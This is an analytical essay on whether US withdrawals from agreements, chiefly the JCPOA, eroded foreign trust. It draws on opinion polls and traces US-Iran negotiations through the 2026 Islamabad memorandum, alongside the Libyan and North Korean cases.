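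Gallup asks people in more than 130 countries whether they approve of US leadership. Ray, Vigers and Ritter's *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* puts median approval at 49 per cent in 2009, 30 per cent in both the first and last years of Trump's first term, 39 per cent in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, approval fell most in Germany, by 39 points. Gallup's *US Leadership Approval* shows a 14-point drop among NATO members, to 21 per cent. These figures measure approval of American leaders, who can be unpopular and still keep agreements.

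### What Iranians expected

Iranians had more reason than Swedes or Canadians to judge the United States by how it treated an agreement. The University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) has surveyed them regularly with the Toronto firm IranPoll. These are usually telephone surveys of about 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the figures below come from CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion on the War in Ukraine and Nuclear Options* (2022). The journalist Barbara Slavin, LobeLog (*Iranian Public May Be Turning More Skeptical, Hostile Toward US*) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*New poll*) reported the others from earlier CISSM surveys.

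| Date | Expect the US to honour the JCPOA (%) | Confident the other powers will (%) | Approve of the JCPOA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2015 | 45 | – | 76 |
| December 2016 | 19 | 51 | – |
| May–June 2017 | 24 | 53 | 67 |
| January 2018 | – | 60 | 55 |
| December 2018 | – | – | 51 |
| May 2019 | – | 41 | 47 |
| October 2019 | – | 30 | 42 |
| October 2020 | 30 | – | 44 |
| February 2021 | 38 | 43 | 51 |
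| September 2021 | 33 | 48 | 48 |
| July 2022 | 32 | 47 | 47 |

CISSM changed the wording of its question about the United States. Until 2017 it asked whether people were confident that the United States would live up to its obligations. From 2021 it asked how likely that was if the United States rejoined the deal, and in October 2020 it asked the same kind of question about a possible Biden presidency. The apparent rise from 24 to 30 per cent therefore doesn't show that Iranians trusted the United States more after the exit.

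Most of the Iranian public's loss of trust in Washington came well before the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018. *Latest poll shows plummeting domestic support Iran nuclear deal* reports that less than a year after the deal, while Obama was still president, barely a quarter of Iranians were confident that the United States would comply. By December 2016, a month after Trump's election, 77.5 per cent were not confident that it would. CISSM (2017) reported in January 2017 that majorities already thought Iran had not received most of the promised benefits and that the deal had not improved living conditions.

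Approval of the deal also fell by 12 points in the months before January 2018, but by only 4 points between January and December, a period that includes the American exit. The public already expected the United States to break its word, so people learned little when it did. That doesn't mean the exit was harmless, because their earlier distrust came partly from expecting it.

After the US exit, Iranians' confidence in the countries that had stayed in the deal fell by much more. In January 2018, 60 per cent of Iranians were confident that Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China would meet their obligations, and by October 2019 only 30 per cent were. Those governments had not brought back their sanctions, but they had failed to deliver the trade that Iran expected. IranPoll (2020) attributed Iranians' loss of faith in world powers' promises to the missing benefits and the US withdrawal.

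Most Iranians distrusted the United States but were still open to another agreement. In February 2021, 60 per cent thought the United States was unlikely to keep its side of a restored deal, yet 69 per cent supported returning to the nuclear limits if Washington began fulfilling its obligations, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Many Iranians seem to have wanted the United States to act rather than make promises.

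Iranians still felt this way after the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran. Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, surveyed 1,000 Iranians that September and October. Three-quarters thought Trump had used negotiations to buy time while Israel and the United States prepared for war. Half said Iran should not resume talks until it was confident that Washington wanted a mutually beneficial agreement, and another three in ten wanted credible assurances against a new attack first. Even so, a majority could accept new temporary limits like those of 2015. More than seven in ten thought an acceptable deal had to proceed step by step, with Iran receiving benefits in return for its concessions.

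For the first time in these surveys, a slim majority also wanted Iran to develop nuclear weapons, up from 30 or 36 per cent in July 2022, depending on the question's wording. The bombing is a more likely cause of that rise than a withdrawal seven years earlier.

### Can such answers be believed?

Iranians may hesitate to criticize their government to a stranger on the telephone. Gallagher and colleagues asked about trust in the authorities both directly and indirectly, since a large gap between the answers would suggest that people were hiding their views. About half expressed trust either way, slightly more when asked directly. Respondents were also willing to criticize the government. In July 2022, 61 per cent of those asked whether foreign sanctions or domestic mismanagement and corruption had hurt the economy more chose mismanagement and corruption.

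This is some reassurance that respondents answered honestly, but distrust of the United States is the safe answer in Iran, so the CISSM surveys could still overstate it. Even honest answers can reflect what the authorities want people to hear. Among Iranians who had heard of the war in Ukraine, 54 per cent thought it definitely or probably true that the United States was helping to develop banned chemical and biological weapons there, a claim Russia had spread. Fear and state media affect every survey to some degree, so changes between surveys are more reliable evidence than the levels in any one survey.

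Pew's 2026 survey did not cover China, Russia or Iran. According to China Daily (2017), Pew's 2017 survey left out China but included Russia, one of only two countries out of 37 where Trump scored higher than Obama. Russians were rating a president who had promised to abandon several agreements, so their answers can hardly measure trust in American promises.

Gallup found in 2025 that Russians leaned strongly towards China over the United States, more out of hostility to Washington than enthusiasm for Beijing. Russia was at war, the state controlled television, and some kinds of dissent were crimes, so these answers may mainly show how far people repeat the official line. Chinese respondents live with similar censorship. Polls in either country would be better evidence of how the government presents the United States to its people than of how far its negotiators would trust an American pledge.

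### Wars, tariffs and Greenland

Pew interviewed people between 8 February and 13 May 2026. The United States had withdrawn from 66 international organizations in January, and it went to war with Iran on 28 February. Pew's statistical analysis suggests that views of the United States worsened in some countries as the war went on. In the median country, 18 per cent of people approved of Trump's handling of tariffs, and 14 per cent approved of his handling of Greenland, which he wanted to acquire from Denmark, a NATO ally.

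Too much happened at once for the fall in trust since 2022 to be attributed to withdrawals. Differences between countries also suggest other causes, because people everywhere saw the United States leave the same agreements. Between 2022 and 2026, the share who called the United States a reliable partner rose from 59 to 65 per cent in Hungary and from 83 to 87 per cent in Israel. Trust fell most among Swedes, who were also among the most hostile to Trump's handling of Greenland, with 3 per cent approving.

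The officials who negotiate treaties can study the text, intelligence reports and opinion in the US Senate, and they may sign an agreement with a country their voters distrust if its terms protect their own country. Public opinion matters more to them when an agreement needs a vote at home, or when a political opponent can call them naive for trusting the United States.

### Distrust of a leader or of the country?

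The recovery of 2021 suggests that during Trump's first term most people in allied countries distrusted him more than they distrusted the United States. In South Korea in 2017, 71 per cent of those who had no confidence in Trump still had a favourable view of the country. *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated* (Schulman 2026) finds that people have since become less willing to separate their view of the country from their view of its president. By 2026, 68 per cent of South Koreans without confidence in Trump had a negative view of the United States.

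Schulman measures how closely opinions of the president and the country are linked using a correlation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. Across 23 countries, the median correlation was 0.31 in 2017, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.55 in 2026. His figures for 20 countries also allow a comparison of the two opinions over time. Favourable views measure liking rather than trust, but they help show whether people blame the country for its president.

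| Year | President | Median confidence in the president (%) | Median favourable view of the US (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Trump | 20.5 | 48 |
| 2019 | Trump | 29 | 51.5 |
| 2023 | Biden | 54 | 58.5 |
| 2024 | Biden | 47 | 54 |
| 2025 | Trump | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| 2026 | Trump | 21.5 | 36 |

Trump was about as unpopular in 2026 as in 2017, but the United States' rating was 12 points lower. One explanation is that foreigners excused Americans for electing him once and held them responsible for doing it again. Views of the country may not stay so closely tied to views of the president. In France, Germany, Spain and Britain, the correlation between the two was also high early in the Iraq war, at about 0.5, but by 2008, while Bush was still president, it had fallen to between 0.32 and 0.39. Views of Russia and China have also become more closely tied to views of Vladimir Putin and Xi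 Jinping, so part of the change may have nothing to do with the United States.

Even if people distrust Trump alone, that is only partly reassuring to a country considering a long agreement. A ten-year agreement spans at least two presidential elections, and the share of people who consider the United States reliable fell by half after one election.

The change of president improved opinion least among Iranians, who had lost the most from a withdrawal. When CISSM asked them to imagine a Biden victory, 30 per cent thought the United States would honour a restored deal. A month after he took office, 38 per cent did. By September 2021, eight months into his presidency and with the sanctions Trump had restored still in force, the share had fallen to 33 per cent.

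## What guarantees has Iran asked for, and what happened when it signed again?

Joe Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to return to the JCPOA, and Iran wanted sanctions lifted. Indirect talks began in Vienna that April and continued, with long breaks, until September 2022 without producing a deal. Iranian officials refused to meet the Americans, so European diplomats carried proposals between them. Much of the argument was about what would happen to Iran if another US president withdrew from the deal.

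### What Iran asked for in Vienna

Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, said in February 2021 that Washington had to lift sanctions in practice, not only on paper, and that Iran would check this before returning to the nuclear limits. To check, Iran would have to sell oil and receive the payment through ordinary banks.

Iran also wanted a legal assurance against a second US withdrawal. In November 2021 its foreign ministry listed among its conditions a guarantee that no later US administration would leave the deal. Iran wanted protection for foreign investors as well. In 2018 the United States had given them at most 180 days to wind up their business.

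Biden's officials answered that no president could give such a guarantee. Even a treaty would not have stopped a successor from leaving, so Biden could promise only what he would do himself. In a joint statement with Britain, France and Germany in October 2021, he committed the United States to stay in full compliance as long as Iran did.

Republicans made clear that the pledge might mean little after Biden left office. In February 2022, 33 Republican senators wrote to him that a deal without Senate approval would probably be torn up in the opening days of the next administration, as early as January 2025. That month, Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress could at least issue a political statement supporting the agreement. Such a statement would have had no legal force, but it would have given Iran useful evidence of the opposition's intentions. In March,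 49 of the 50 Republican senators announced that they would not back the deal.

### Making an exit less harmful

Because nobody could rule out another US exit, the negotiators looked for ways to limit the damage. One idea was a long wind-down period, during which foreign firms could continue existing contracts without facing secondary sanctions. Suppose a factory in Iran costs $100 million and earns $40 million a year. An investor would recover about $20 million during a 180-day wind-down, but the full cost during one lasting two and a half years. The longer period could make the investment worth the risk even if the investor expects the United States to leave.

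The wind-down is a weak guarantee because it is itself an American promise. A president willing to abandon the agreement could also abandon the wind-down, and a bank deciding whether to handle an Iranian payment would have to allow for that.

The other idea relied on Iran's own equipment. Since 2019 Iran had installed advanced centrifuges that the JCPOA did not allow. Western governments preferred that Iran destroy them or send them abroad. Iran wanted to store them at home under the IAEA's seal, so that it could restart them quickly if the United States left again. Diplomats called this an "inherent guarantee" because it did not depend on anyone's promises.

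Stored centrifuges would have protected Iran better than a legal text, but they would also have made it easier for Iran to leave the deal. The original deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The stored centrifuges, and the experience Iran had gained by running them, would have shortened that time. Any arrangement that let Iran recover quickly from an American exit reduced what the United States gained by rejoining.

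### How much did the dispute over guarantees matter?

The dispute over guarantees slowed the talks and made the possible deal worse for both sides, but it probably didn't end them. By early March 2022 the negotiators had a nearly complete text that included substitutes for the guarantees. Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, then demanded written assurances that Western sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran, and the talks paused. After that, Iran and the United States argued for months over whether to remove the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, from the US list of terrorist organizations.

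The EU circulated what it called a final text in August. Iran no longer insisted on the IRGC demand, but it asked for firmer guarantees and for an end to the IAEA's investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Washington would not agree to end the investigation in return for a deal, and described Iran's reply of 1 September as not constructive. Within weeks Iran was suppressing nationwide protests and Russia was using Iranian drones in Ukraine, which made a deal much harder for Biden to defend at home.

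Iran may have pressed for a legal guarantee partly because it knew that Washington could not give one and would have to offer something else. But its officials spent months negotiating over substitutes, which suggests that they really were worried about another US withdrawal.

### Two sets of talks that ended in war

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and resumed economic pressure on Iran. In March he wrote to Khamenei proposing talks, which began in Oman on 12 April. The two sides met five times and planned a sixth meeting for 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

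Trump pointed out that he had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement and that Israel attacked on day 61. The deadline gave Iran some warning, but Iran was due to meet American negotiators two days after the attack. In January 2026 Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, recalled that the attack had come during negotiations and asked what guarantee there was that it would not happen again, according to TRT Haber's *İran, ABD ile müzakereye açık olduğunu yineledi*.

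In the meantime Iran had lost the UN sanctions relief it had gained in 2015. Under snapback, any JCPOA participant could notify the Security Council that another was not meeting its commitments. The old UN sanctions then returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Western governments could therefore restore the sanctions without Russia or China being able to stop them. Iran had no comparable remedy for an American breach and could only resume the activities it had given up.

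Trump's first administration had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States could no longer use it after leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered it on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The Council voted down a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the snapback power was due to expire.

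Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. The Europeans had a strong case on the facts because Iran was by then far beyond the nuclear limits, but Iran had exceeded them in response to the American exit. For Tehran, this meant that the European governments that had stayed in the JCPOA had also restored sanctions.

American and Iranian negotiators met again on 6 February 2026, and Iran presented a proposal at talks on 26 February. The United States and Israel attacked two days later and killed Khamenei. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* blames Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, for misunderstanding Iran's nuclear programme and negotiating position, and argues that his accounts probably helped persuade Trump that Iran was not negotiating seriously. The association had not seen the Iranian proposal and relied on officials'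 descriptions of it. Many Iranians believed the 2025 talks had been a cover for an attack. If the association is right, the 2026 talks were not necessarily one, but that would have done little to reassure Iran's leaders.

Iran now wanted a guarantee against war as well as sanctions. In March its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued that a ceasefire without firm assurances against new attacks would lack credibility, according to Shafaq News' *Iran warns ceasefire without security guarantees would lack credibility* (2026).

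### The Islamabad memorandum

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in early April, but talks in Islamabad failed to settle the war. The United States blockaded Iranian ports, and Iran kept most shipping out of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. After two more months of mediation, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the 14-point Islamabad memorandum on 17 June. Iran had signed an agreement with the president who had left the JCPOA in 2018 and bombed Iran twice during negotiations.

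Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, let Pezeshkian sign the document despite having a "different view" of what it should contain. It left the nuclear questions to a final deal, which the two sides were to conclude within 60 days unless both agreed to extend the talks. US Vice-President JD Vance counted the 60 days from 18 June, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026).

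The order of the steps mattered at least as much as their content. Under the JCPOA, Iran had shipped out its uranium and taken down centrifuges before the main sanctions relief began. The memorandum, published in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), put several American steps first. Under paragraph 13, talks on the final deal would start only after both sides had begun carrying out the paragraphs on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil sales and frozen funds, and the talks depended on those measures continuing. Iran only had to keep its nuclear programme as it was during the talks.

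| Commitment | When it was due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides and their allies end all military operations, including in Lebanon, and make no threats of force | On signing | New strikes within two weeks; sustained fighting from 7 July |
| The US lifts its naval blockade | Begun on signing, complete in 30 days | The US reimposed it on 14 July |
| Iran uses its "best efforts" to arrange safe passage through Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days | Traffic restored within 30 days | Iranian forces fired on ships, then declared the strait closed |
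| The US issues waivers for Iranian oil exports | On signing, until sanctions end | The US issued a licence, then revoked it in July |
| The US makes Iran's frozen funds available | On implementation, by procedures still to be agreed | Iran was still demanding the money in September |
| The US imposes no new sanctions and sends no more forces to the region | Until the final deal | Iran complained of both after the collapse |
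| The US ends all sanctions; the two sides settle what happens to Iran's enriched uranium, at least by diluting it | Under the final deal | No final deal |

A binding Security Council resolution was also to endorse the final deal. This would have avoided the ambiguity of the resolution that endorsed the JCPOA, though the United States could still have vetoed any attempt to enforce it.

American critics thought the terms were too generous to Iran. Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, called them an economic windfall for Iran that demanded little in return. A contributor to *An Analysis of the U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed that Washington had gained no new concessions. The contributor attributed Washington's loss of leverage to the 2018 exit, which had freed Iran to rebuild its programme.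 That explanation leaves out Iran's hold on the strait, which gave Trump an urgent reason to end the war regardless of the 2018 exit.

The memorandum protected Iran less than its text suggests, because the United States could easily reverse most of its early steps. The memorandum promised oil waivers until sanctions ended, but the Treasury's licence ran only to 21 August. Any money Iran had already received for its oil was safe, but its right to sell more depended on the Treasury.

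### Who broke it first?

The first fighting came about two weeks after the deal was announced. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back. Negotiators still met in Qatar on 30 June and 1 July. According to the United States, the IRGC then fired on three merchant ships. US forces began striking again on 7 July, and by the following night they had hit about 90 targets in a second round, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026).

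At a NATO summit on 8 July, a reporter asked Trump whether the memorandum was dead. "As far as I'm concerned, it's over," he replied, according to The Media Line's *US-Iran Deal Unravels as Missiles and Sanctions Return*. Washington revoked the oil licence, and on 10 July Trump notified Congress that military operations had resumed, though he also said talks would continue. Iran attacked American bases and several neighbouring states, and on 12 July the IRGC declared the strait closed.

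Washington says Iran promised safe passage and then shot at merchant ships. Iran said the ships had not coordinated their passage with Tehran, and officials also justified its actions by pointing to Israel's continued operations in Lebanon, which the memorandum had said would end. *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Iranian foreign ministry accused Washington of continuously violating its obligations and said Iran would follow a rule of "commitment for commitment". Later in July, according to NewsX, Gharibabadi said that the United States had broken the memorandum first and that Iran had suspended all its own commitments.

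Each side can cite the memorandum against the other. Shooting at ships is hard to reconcile with "best efforts" to arrange safe passage, even if Iran was entitled to set the routes. But the memorandum also made commitments on behalf of the two countries' allies, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had said before the signing that it did not bind his country and that Israeli troops would stay in southern Lebanon. The United States had promised something that it could not or would not make Israel do. Trump also threatened to resume attacks if Iran did not reach a final deal, which Davenport considers an apparent violation of the memorandum's ban on threats.

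In direct exchanges between the United States and Iran, the Iranian attacks on ships seem to have come before the American strikes. That makes the American response easier to defend than the exit from the JCPOA, which came while Iran was complying. If Israel's conduct counts, the memorandum was breached almost from the start. By 25 July the New York Times had found violations of nearly all of its 14 points, according to The Indian Express (2026).

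Divisions inside Iran may have caused part of the trouble. The historian Arash Azizi suggested to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, that opponents of the deal feared 60 days of normal traffic would make it harder for Iran to regain control of the strait. If so, Iran's president had signed a promise that powerful people at home did not want to keep, a difficulty American presidents also face.

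The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in June that the memorandum ignored a lesson of almost 25 years of nuclear diplomacy with Iran, which is that precise agreements work better than vague ones. The dispute over shipping supports this. Washington believed Iran had accepted unrestricted passage, while Tehran thought it had kept authority over the traffic. The two governments had agreed to set up a body to monitor the memorandum. Talks in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June had also created a working group on disputes, but the fighting resumed within days.

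### After the memorandum

The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an extension or a final deal. Both sides had violated the ceasefire and had spent little time on nuclear issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026). On 19 August Trump announced "Economic Warfare" against Iran. At that point Iran did not appear to be making a concerted effort to rebuild its nuclear programme.

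In September, Iran offered a seven-day plan through mediators at the UN. The United States would lift the blockade and some sanctions, and Iran would restore normal shipping by the sixth day and reopen direct nuclear talks on the seventh (Business Today, *Trump rejects Iran’s 7 day truce proposal, signals post midterm strike timeline*). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States had already accepted such conditions in June.

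Trump rejected the plan on 26 September. Mike Waltz, his ambassador to the UN, said in an interview reported by the Israeli news site ynet that it was sound logic for the president not to trust the Iranians after the experience of a few months earlier. Iran could have given the same reason for not trusting the United States.

Iran later shortened the timetable to two days, with the United States acting on the first day. In remarks carried by Iran's state-run Mehr News Agency, Gharibabadi said an agreement had to include a permanent end to the war on all fronts and to the blockade, the release of frozen assets, and the lifting of certain sanctions, including those on oil. The United States had since added new sanctions, and he wanted those settled too, so that they could not become a new bargaining chip. He said the two sides were still some way from agreement because the United States wanted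 to postpone some of its steps.

In November, Araghchi said the June memorandum was "no longer on the table". He saw no point in signing an agreement that might be broken within two months and lead back to war, according to The Asian Age's *Iran FM Araghchi Sets Terms for US Deal, Rejects ‘Any Agreement’*. He wanted one that would prevent another war. He was open to a settlement over Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium but ruled out sending it abroad. On 31 October, he had said Iran saw no need to meet the Americans at that stage, although Vance had written to propose direct talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

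Trump made his own demand in late October, saying that Iran must guarantee never to have a nuclear weapon, Radio Farda reported. On 21 November he told Fox News that he wanted a "permanent" agreement that a future "incompetent president" could not undo, and complained that Iranian officials would make a deal and "break the deal the next day", according to Inquisitr's *Trump seeks 'permanent' deal to prevent Iranian nuclear weapon* (2026). He did not explain how he would get such an agreement, which Biden's officials had told Iran was impossible when it asked for one in Vienna.

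On 1 December, Trump said the United States was not seeking an agreement and wanted a lasting end to the war, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump*. He had indicated that he would wait until January to decide what to do next. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'* notes that Democrats, who had won both chambers of Congress in November and were trying to restrict money for the war, would take control on 3 January.

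### Willingness or price?

Iran remained willing to sign a deal, but its terms changed considerably. It came close to an agreement with Biden in 2022, negotiated with Trump in 2025 and again in 2026, signed in June that year, and was still exchanging proposals with Washington through Qatar and Pakistan in November. In Vienna, it had discussed returning to strict nuclear limits if it could verify the sanctions relief and recover quickly from another US withdrawal. In June 2026 it wanted several benefits before it would negotiate about its nuclear programme, and by the autumn it wanted American action on the first day.

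Distrust can make a government demand more of the benefits up front without making it refuse a deal altogether, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a deal offers Iran benefits worth 100 in return for concessions it values at 60. If Iran expects the United States to deliver with probability 0.9, the benefits have an expected value of 90, so Iran can make all its concessions first. At a probability of 0.3, the expected value falls to 30 and Iran should refuse those terms. But if a share *s* of the benefits comes first and cannot be taken back, the deal is worth 100*s* + 0.3 × 100(1 − *s*). That reaches 60 when *s* is about 0.43, so Iran could still sign if it received about 43 per cent of the benefits before it gave anything up.

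The events of 2026 fit this pattern, but they are poor evidence about the 2018 exit in particular. Iran had survived a war, had a new leader and could close the strait, so it might have demanded early benefits even from a country it trusted. Gharibabadi's main complaint in the autumn was that the United States had reneged at least three times in a year and a half, all long after 2018. In June Iran accepted only a temporary arrangement that left its uranium in place. It has not shown since 2018 that it would again make large nuclear concessions in return for American promises.

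Keeping the uranium at home gives Iran something to fall back on if the other side stops complying, much as the stored centrifuges would have done in 2022. The uranium is also what Trump most wants out of Iran's reach. In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep the uranium, and asked for access to count it.

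## What did North Korea learn from Libya and Iran?

North Korean officials usually point to Libya when they explain why their country will keep its nuclear weapons. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later American and European aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. The National Interest's *Libya*, an opinion article, calls this intervention a betrayal that made an agreement to disarm North Korea even harder to reach. A piece in Ethics & International Affairs, from the week that Trump left the JCPOA, described the withdrawal as another warning to Pyongyang that a deal with Trump might last only as long as his presidency unless the Senate approved it as a treaty.

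### Libya's bargain

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Within weeks American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. The nuclear programme was weak. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but received only two, and inspectors found no evidence that it had started to build a weapon.

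The benefits promised to Libya were vague. Bush (2003), in *Remarks on the Decision by Colonel Muammar Abu Minyar al-Qadhafi of Libya*, said that Libya's "good faith will be returned" and that the country could regain a secure place among nations. A senior official denied that the two sides had specifically discussed lifting sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*. But Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, wrote that Washington had offered to lift sanctions in exchange for Libya dismantling its weapons program. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

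Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that Libya also sought a security guarantee but did not get one. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said his father worried that disarming would make it easier for Western powers to back an uprising against him.

Britain went a little further. In a 2006 letter, reproduced in Jones Parry (2006), *Lettre datée du 28 juin 2006*, it promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. Britain and Libya also renounced force against each other, in the language of the UN Charter, and recalled an earlier promise not to promote civil unrest in each other's countries. Nguyen reported in *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances* that the United States had no plans for a similar agreement.

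In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters and a civil war began. The Security Council authorized intervention on 17 March, and American strikes started two days later. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said in its *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya* that the strikes were meant to enforce the Council's resolution and prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. NATO ended its operations only after rebels had killed Gaddafi in October.

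The United States did not leave any agreement with Libya. It had delivered the sanctions relief and had never promised to stay out of a Libyan civil war. Britain's position is harder to defend, because helping rebels is hard to reconcile with its promise about civil unrest, though it could cite the Security Council's authorization of force. Libya is therefore poor evidence that Washington breaks its agreements. But a government facing a demand to disarm also cares about its security afterwards, and Libya's experience suggests that this can change within a decade even if the other side has delivered what it promised.

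Keeping his nuclear programme probably would not have saved Gaddafi. Senior Libyans told Braut-Hegghammer that they had been five years from a bomb in 2003, which she considers clearly unrealistic. Gaddafi had also secretly kept some chemical weapons, which the new government found after his death, but they did not deter anyone.

### Pyongyang's reading

North Korea drew its conclusion on 22 March 2011, three days after the American strikes on Libya began. Its foreign ministry claimed that Washington had used "sweet words" such as "guarantee of security" to coax Libya into disarming and had then "swallowed it up by force". The ministry said North Korea had been right to put its military first. *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* (Griswold, 2011), an article in an American communist newspaper, quotes the statement at length.

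The statement was wrong about the guarantee, which Libya had wanted but never received. The fear could still be sincere. If anything, the true story is more discouraging for North Korea, because it shows that Washington can keep its specific promises to a government and still help overthrow it.

### North Korea's own broken deal

North Korea had its own experience of an agreement with the United States. In October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, a political commitment like the JCPOA. North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon under international inspection. In return, the United States was to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The two countries were also to move towards normal relations.

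In the American account, North Korea cheated. In October 2002 US officials confronted Pyongyang about a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and said North Korean officials had admitted to it. The US-led consortium that supplied the oil then stopped deliveries.

The North Korean account starts with earlier delays. Oil had often arrived late, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, when the first reactor should have been nearly finished. That January, George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". Pyongyang denied having admitted to an enrichment programme and blamed Washington for ending the deal. It restarted its plutonium work, expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

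Both accounts are partly right. According to the Arms Control Association, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's nuclear smuggling network, said in 2004 that he had secretly helped North Korea, Libya and Iran. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a modern enrichment plant. It is less clear how far the enrichment programme had got by 2002. Some American officials also wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the enrichment finding was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the deal.

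The Agreed Framework resembles the INF Treaty in that the United States was responding to a breach, and the JCPOA in that a new president disliked his predecessor's deal. Letting the framework collapse did harm because it ended a plutonium freeze that had held for eight years, and nothing replaced it.

### Spring 2018

Trump announced the exit from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, and said in the same speech that Mike Pompeo was on his way to North Korea to prepare a summit with its leader, Kim Jong Un. "When I make promises, I keep them," Trump said. North Korea released three American prisoners to Pompeo the next day.

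A dispute over Libya nearly stopped the summit. Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, had told CBS in late April that the administration was looking at the "Libya model", in which Kim would give up his weapons quickly before receiving anything. Kim Kye-gwan, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, responded on 16 May in a statement published in full in the BBC's *North Korea*. He rejected "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards" and called it absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with Libya, which had been at an early stage of nuclear development. He also blamed "the likes of Bolton" for setbacks in earlier talks.

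Trump tried to calm things down the next day, but he took the phrase to mean the 2011 war, when Bolton had meant the 2003 deal. He said that Kim would stay in power if he made an agreement but would meet Libya's fate if he didn't. *The Wrong Model* points out that Pyongyang draws the opposite lesson, because in its view Gaddafi fell after making a deal.

Vice-President Mike Pence then repeated the threat on Fox News. In a statement reproduced by NK Leadership Watch, Choe Son-hui, a vice foreign minister, called him a "political dummy" and said that North Korea had "paid a heavy price" for its weapons to avoid following Libya. Trump cancelled the summit hours later, on 24 May. *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* (Davenport and Atlas, 2018) reports that Kim Kye-gwan replied that his government was ready to talk at any time, and that planning resumed within a day.

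Neither North Korean statement mentioned Iran, although both officials were listing reasons to distrust Washington and the US had left the JCPOA at most about two weeks earlier. That suggests the exit mattered less to them than Libya did. Another possible reason is that criticizing the exit would have meant criticizing Trump, who had made the decision. Both officials insulted Trump's subordinates but not Trump himself, whom Kim still wanted to meet.

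The statements were also a form of bargaining. The Council on Foreign Relations' *North Korea's May 16, 2018 Statements and Their Implications* interprets the first as an attempt to set conditions and to secure talks on an equal footing as a nuclear state. Braut-Hegghammer did connect the two cases in an interview for Good Authority's *This is why North Korea reacted so strongly to Bolton's mention*, saying that after Libya "and now Iran", few states would disarm first and trust that the rewards would follow.

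### Singapore and Hanoi

Kim met Trump in Singapore on 12 June, five weeks after the US exit from the Iran deal. The exit did not stop North Korea from negotiating, but the meeting is weak evidence that Kim trusted an American promise, because he risked so little by going. Beforehand he had released American prisoners and blown up tunnels at his nuclear test site, without letting in inspectors who could have judged the damage. In the joint statement, Trump committed to security guarantees and Kim to the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The statement set no dates and provided for no inspections. The two governments also disagreed about what denuclearization meant, since Pyongyang thought it included the American nuclear weapons that protect South Korea and Japan. Kim also gained a meeting with a sitting American president, which his father and grandfather had never had.

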